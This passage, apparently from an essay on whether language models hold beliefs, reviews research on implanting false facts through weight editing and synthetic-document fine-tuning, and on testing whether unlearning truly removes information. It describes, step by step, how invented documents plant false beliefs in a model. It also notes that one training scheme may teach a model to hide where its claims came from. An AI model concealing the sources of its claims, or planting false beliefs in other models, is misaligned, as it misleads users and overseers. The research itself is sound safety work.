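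The definition based on intellectual virtue excludes cases where someone reaches the truth by luck. Fierro and colleagues describe a judge who carefully follows the evidence and convicts a man, unaware that the evidence is fabricated. If someone secretly swaps the man for the real killer, the judge sentences the right person by accident. A model that guesses birthplaces from names is also lucky when it is right, since the same method would have put Dahl's birthplace in Norway. Fierro and colleagues suggest that studying the mechanisms of recall and guessing could help researchers apply this definition, and Saynova and colleagues' measurements are a step towards that.

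When asked whether language models know anything now, 11 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 54 per cent said no. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent said yes and 31 per cent said no. More people in both groups thought that such models could know things in principle, with 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists saying so. They gave these answers in 2024, and some may have changed their minds as the models improved.

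Exact recall would not be enough to meet the definition that both groups liked best, because a model trained only to predict text can store popular errors as firmly as truths. The claim that a model aims at the truth would need some other basis, such as the fine-tuning that Hofweber and colleagues discuss.

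## Facts implanted in a model and facts removed from it

Tracing a model's answer back to its training text requires reconstructing what the model learned. Researchers can avoid this by choosing what it learns. They can train a model on a made-up fact, or train it to stop giving a fact it used to give, and then compare the retrained model with the original.

Made-up facts, like the mistakes in Terry's history book, help show where an answer came from. Cake recipes usually give an oven temperature of 350°F. If a model answers 450°F after researchers have trained it on documents that give that figure, it almost certainly got the figure from those documents. It is less clear whether the model can do more with the figure than Ryle's parrot could with "Socrates is mortal".

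### Changing one fact in the weights

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tried to correct models' false beliefs, and judged the corrections partly by whether the models' beliefs were logically consistent afterwards. They concluded that the models of the time had belief-like qualities "to only a limited extent", although corrections could make those beliefs much more consistent.

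A year later, Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, the method that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) illustrates it with an edit that makes Emmanuel Macron the President of England. The method treats one table of weights, W, as a memory that turns one list of numbers (a key) into another (a value):

1. Record the key k that reaches the table when the model reads "Emmanuel Macron".
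2. Find a value v that would make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England".
3. Add a small change Δ to the table so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper in which Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, reports that a ROME edit works in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit. Edited models also make up plausible details that nothing supports. This makes it harder to tell whether the Brandenburg Gate in GPT-J's story about an Eiffel Tower in Berlin was inferred from the tower's new location or was just a detail that suited the scene.

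### Forty thousand invented documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, a study from a research programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compared three ways of getting a model to believe something false:

- Prompting: they told the model the false fact in its instructions, using the most effective of twenty persuasive versions.
- Weight editing: they used AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME that is designed to leave the model's other knowledge alone.
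- Synthetic document fine-tuning: they trained the model on invented documents that treat the fact as true.

They made the documents as follows:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true, including supporting details and consequences.
2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, and thought of ideas for each kind.
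3. It wrote the documents, then criticised and revised them.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They trained the model to predict the text of both, but not the tag.

The tag and the web pages stop the model from bringing up the fact everywhere. Without them, a model that had learned a false story about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy.

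In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents for each fact, or about 20 million tokens. They used 24 facts in four groups.

| Group | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Events before the model's training data ended | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution |
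| Events after the training data ended | 5 | In December 2024, the Assad regime in Syria crushed an uprising |

An implanted fact usually began to take hold after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the egregious ones needed the most. One egregious falsehood was that programmers commonly write a comment telling reviewers to ignore the code below it. After training on 40,000 different documents, 80 per cent of the model's answers agreed with this claim, but only 50 per cent did after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

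### Using the fact in distant tasks

The researchers tested whether a model would use the false baking temperature by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task depends on the temperature only indirectly, because hotter ovens may wear out sooner. The researchers used another language model to judge whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and left out unclear answers.

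Models usually used the fact if it was in their prompt or they had trained on the documents, although both kinds of model did worse in practical tasks when the fact was egregiously false. The false law of gravity affected a model's estimate of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. Training on English documents also changed the models' answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

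Weight editing mostly failed these tests. An edited model might learn one part of a story without connecting it to the rest. This is partly because the facts were whole stories, while AlphaEdit replaces one short phrase with another, so the researchers had to break each story into many separate sentences. "The amendment passed by 52 to 48" is short enough to edit, but doesn't identify the amendment. More edits per sentence didn't help. The study therefore shows that many small edits do not produce a connected belief, but it is weaker evidence about how far one simple edit would spread.

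Slocum and colleagues also varied how diverse the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. Models trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions, such as what the baking temperature should be, about as well as models trained on many kinds of document. But the models trained on paraphrases were much less likely to use the fact in distantly related tasks.

Even training on documents does not always change related beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* asks, for example, whether a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 becomes more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. In its experiments, a model with 3 billion weights changed its related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights mostly left unrelated beliefs alone, but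 its related beliefs did not always change much. According to *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, it is still unclear when and how models generalise from new training.

### Arguing with the model

The prompted models may have used the false facts without believing them, only because their instructions told them to. Slocum and colleagues therefore told the models that they had just learned something false and asked them to answer according to what they actually believed. The model with the Kansas story in its prompt now answered, correctly, that the amendment had been defeated, but the model trained on documents about the story still answered that it had passed by 52 per cent to 48.

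In another test, a second model argued against the false fact for four turns. The document-trained models usually kept asserting it and often defended it with details from the invented documents, whereas prompted models often abandoned it. But four turns may be too few, since some of the models that Sokol and colleagues argued with took longer to give in.

Longer reasoning made little difference. When the researchers asked a document-trained version of Qwen3 32B to think critically for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed sides during its reasoning at most 10 per cent of the time. This may only mean that its developers had not trained it to question what it already took to be true.

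The researchers also instructed a model that had not been trained on the documents to pretend that the false facts were true, then put it in situations where a false answer would do real harm. It was much less likely than the document-trained models to give the false answers, at least for the subtle facts and the earlier events. A person pretending that a bridge was safe would also stop pretending if someone was about to drive over it.

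Egregious facts were more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account, this model is an in-between case, like Geraldine. The best predictor of successful implantation was the probability the original model had assigned to the false answer, which explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures.

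Document-trained models often changed their answers when a search tool returned a detailed page contradicting the false fact. But a false page had a similar effect on the original model, even though it had learned the truth in pre-training. So this result shows how strongly search results influence models' answers, rather than a weakness specific to implanted facts.

### Likeness inside the network

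A model might act as though cakes bake at 450°F while its internal activity still represents the claim as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted facts. For all but the most egregiously false claims, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original truth as false.

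However, the probe gave similar results for the prompted models, which abandoned the same claims when asked what they actually believed. So when this probe classifies a claim as true, that is not enough to show that the model has a lasting belief in it.

For a harder test, the researchers implanted twenty false facts and twenty true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added twenty subjects they had not trained it on. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. These probes could learn whatever differences remained between implanted falsehoods and truths. They detected most of the false facts, but missed every false event set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set earlier.

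The later events are weak evidence of implanted belief, because many of them were already plausible to the original model. For example, before December 2024 the Assad regime would have seemed more likely to survive than to fall. The three earlier events are better evidence, because the model's original training text contradicted them.

Detecting an implanted fact with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it either. The invented documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probes may have picked up a trace of this style. Similarly, a person might always remember hearing a piece of news from an excitable friend and still believe it.

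### A model that accepts whatever is in its prompt

Training a model on documents about a fact leaves a record of that fact in the model's weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce the same behaviour without this record. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts and, before each document, put its fact in a special tag. They then put a false fact that was not in the training documents in the tag and asked the model questions that depended on that fact.

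An answer counted as showing belief only if it relied on the fact and never cited the tag or the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the original model's answers met this test 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000. The model sometimes invented authorities to support the new fact and dismissed the truth as out of date.

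For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 other models, each on documents about a single fact. The model with the tag did almost as well as these on questions about a fact's consequences, except for events after its training data ended, but it backed down more easily when challenged. After further training that rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt, it matched the single-fact models on some tests. This training may teach the model to hide where its claims came from, and Sutradhar and Roger warn that it makes their own measure less trustworthy.

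They also translated the activity in the model's middle layers into words and looked for "false", "wrong" and similar terms. In the original model, these terms appeared much more often when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. This is evidence that the trained model was not internally marking the fact as false, though a model that doesn't mark a fact as false may still not believe it.

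The new method did less damage in one respect. The model trained on thousands of facts mostly kept its ability to tell real things from invented ones, for example when asked whether Hogwarts is real or fictional, while the single-fact models got worse at this.

This model resembles Roger after the hypnotist left him ready to believe anything Lane said. Its training made it suggestible, but the fact came from the prompt. Unlike Roger, it keeps nothing once the prompt is gone, so at most it believes the fact for one conversation.

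### Does an implanted fact count as a belief?

If the right behaviour is enough for belief, the model implanted with the claim that cakes bake at 450°F can believe it in much the same way as it believes ordinary facts. It must give that figure when asked, use it in other tasks and keep to it under challenge. The case for belief is weaker for the model given a false law of gravity. The researchers implanted both claims in the same way, so any difference comes from how well each claim fitted what the model had already learned, not from the fact that it was implanted.

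The tests give less support to the ground claim. They show that some state produces the false answers and that probes often fail to distinguish this state from ordinary knowledge. They do not show that one state, or a connected group of states, produces the oven code, the bakery's safety rules and the answer to a direct question. To find out, researchers would have to disable part of the network and see whether all three changed together.

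The history claim is also compatible with the model believing the implanted fact, as long as learning from text is the right sort of history. The documents were invented, but people also acquire beliefs from liars, and Terry acquired his from a careless historian. The implanted fact also passes the test that requires a fitting answer, past exposure and a surviving trace. A successful weight edit would be closer to Swampman's case, since the model would have a state for the fact without ever having read it. Unlike Swampman's states, though, this one would have been chosen on purpose by the editor.

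How the model learned these claims is more troubling than their falsehood. Slocum and colleagues put a notice on every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Only the egregious facts took hold less strongly as a result. When asked, the model could recognise that the documents were unreliable, but it still absorbed most of their claims. Williams thought factual beliefs are characteristically based on evidence, and a person who read such a notice 40,000 times would normally not believe the documents.

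People sometimes remember a rumour but forget hearing that it was false, and we still say they believe the rumour. So failing to respond to a warning doesn't rule out belief, especially in a model that responds to evidence at other times. One kind of training did prevent belief. When the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend, it did not keep the false facts once they removed the instruction.

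The order of training creates a difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues, who think that a state can become a belief by surviving fine-tuning that rewards truth. Llama's developers had fine-tuned it to be a helpful assistant before Slocum and colleagues trained it to predict the invented documents, so the implanted state, unlike the model's ordinary knowledge, did not go through that selection. If two such states now played exactly the same role in the model, Hofweber and colleagues might have to call only one of them a belief. That view is possible, but defending it would require an argument that does not rely on anything the model can now do.

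### Removing a fact or only hiding it

Developers may want a model to forget things, such as how to make a weapon. Training it to do so is called unlearning. A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information or may still have it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define real removal with the example of the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949 and the model's training text had said so. If unlearning had removed the date completely, the model's final weights would not be predictably different. In symbols,

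I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I measures how much one reveals about the other.

Nobody can check this directly without training the model many times on different dates. Earlier researchers instead retaught a model the removed facts to see whether it learned them unusually fast. But "unusually fast" is hard to define, and a model that answers correctly after such a test may have relearned the facts during it.

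### Retraining on other facts

Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining the model on only some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten:

1. Choose a collection of facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Train the model to stop giving any of them.
3. Retrain it on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining never mentioned.

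For example, retraining a model on the year Pac-Man came out (1980) cannot teach it the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain (1975). If the model gives 1975 again after this retraining, the retraining has probably undone a general tendency to withhold dates. Similarly, if Kent had given the colour of the other car, that would have been evidence that he was remembering rather than relearning.

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tried three ways of making it forget. One trained the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted facts while staying good at other text. Another, called RMU, scrambled its internal activity when it read about them. The third trained it on wrong answers. They measured success by the

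recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

where both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining.

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with all three methods for facts from pre-training, which included dates in twentieth-century history, exam questions and technical questions about biology and cybersecurity. Because the tests were multiple-choice, usually with four options, guessing would account for some of this recovery. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the original model scored 60 per cent and the unlearned one scored 53 per cent after retraining. Guessing alone would give 25 per cent, so the unlearned model would have recovered 28 of the original's 35 points above chance, or 80 per cent. That would still be strong evidence that most of the information had survived.

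The researchers also invented people with random birth years and fine-tuned the model on these facts before trying to remove them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35 per cent for the other two methods, which is not far above what guessing could produce. The researchers suspect that information from a short period of fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove. But retraining had brought the information back in an earlier version of the experiment, in which some names accidentally appeared twice with different birth years. So this difference between pre-training and fine-tuning needs testing on more than one collection of facts.

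### Two checks on the test

Retraining might improve a model's score even if the model had never known the missing answers, so Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the invented people. Its highest score on the remaining birth years was 31.2 per cent, only a little better than guessing.

The opposite danger is that retraining fails to reveal information that is still there. To check this, the researchers built a model in which they knew the information had survived. They taught the invented birth years to the first half of the network, keeping the second half fixed, until the model was right 98 per cent of the time. Then they kept the first half fixed and trained the second half to stop giving some people's birth years but not others'. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the birth years the model was trained to stop giving, and was 82 per cent on the rest. Retraining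 soon brought the 35 per cent back up to 83.

These checks make a high recovery rate convincing evidence that a trace survived. A low rate is less conclusive, because if each fact were hidden in its own way in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest.

Sutradhar and Roger mention that researchers have since used invented documents for unlearning too, teaching a model plausible falsehoods in place of dangerous knowledge. A model that confidently gives the false version may still retain the true one. Deeb and Roger tried a simpler form of this idea by training on wrong answers, and most of the pre-trained information survived. They would test the newer method the same way, by correcting some of the falsehoods and checking whether the model then told the truth about the others.

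### Did the model believe the fact while it was hidden?

Suppose a model stops giving 1975 as the year Juan Carlos became king, and retraining it on the dates of other events brings the answer back. The information must have been in the model all along, but it doesn't follow that the model believed it.

A defender of the behaviour claim could say that unlearning masked the belief, as Joe's stinginess masks his belief that there is beer in his fridge. But Joe still goes to the fridge when he is thirsty, so the comparison works only if the model also still used the date in some way. One could test this by asking it whether Juan Carlos became king before or after Pac-Man came out, or by asking it to plan an exhibition in chronological order. If it ordered the events correctly but never gave the year, it would be reasonable to say that it believed the date but did not state it. Deeb and Roger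 asked only for the facts themselves, using multiple-choice questions, so their results do not settle this.

If the model failed every such task, there would be little reason to attribute the belief to it during that time. A defender of the ground claim would agree if the surviving state still contained the information but no longer produced any of the behaviour by which people judge belief.

The model's case differs from that of Kate, who still believed that Elizabeth died in 1603 when her mind went blank in her exam. Kate needed only to calm down, whereas the model needed further training on hundreds of facts, which changed its weights. The retraining did not contain the year 1975, so it is not quite like making a steel plate fragile by replacing the steel with glass, which is already fragile. But it did restore the model's readiness to use what it had stored, and for anyone who thinks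 of belief as a disposition, that readiness is what matters.
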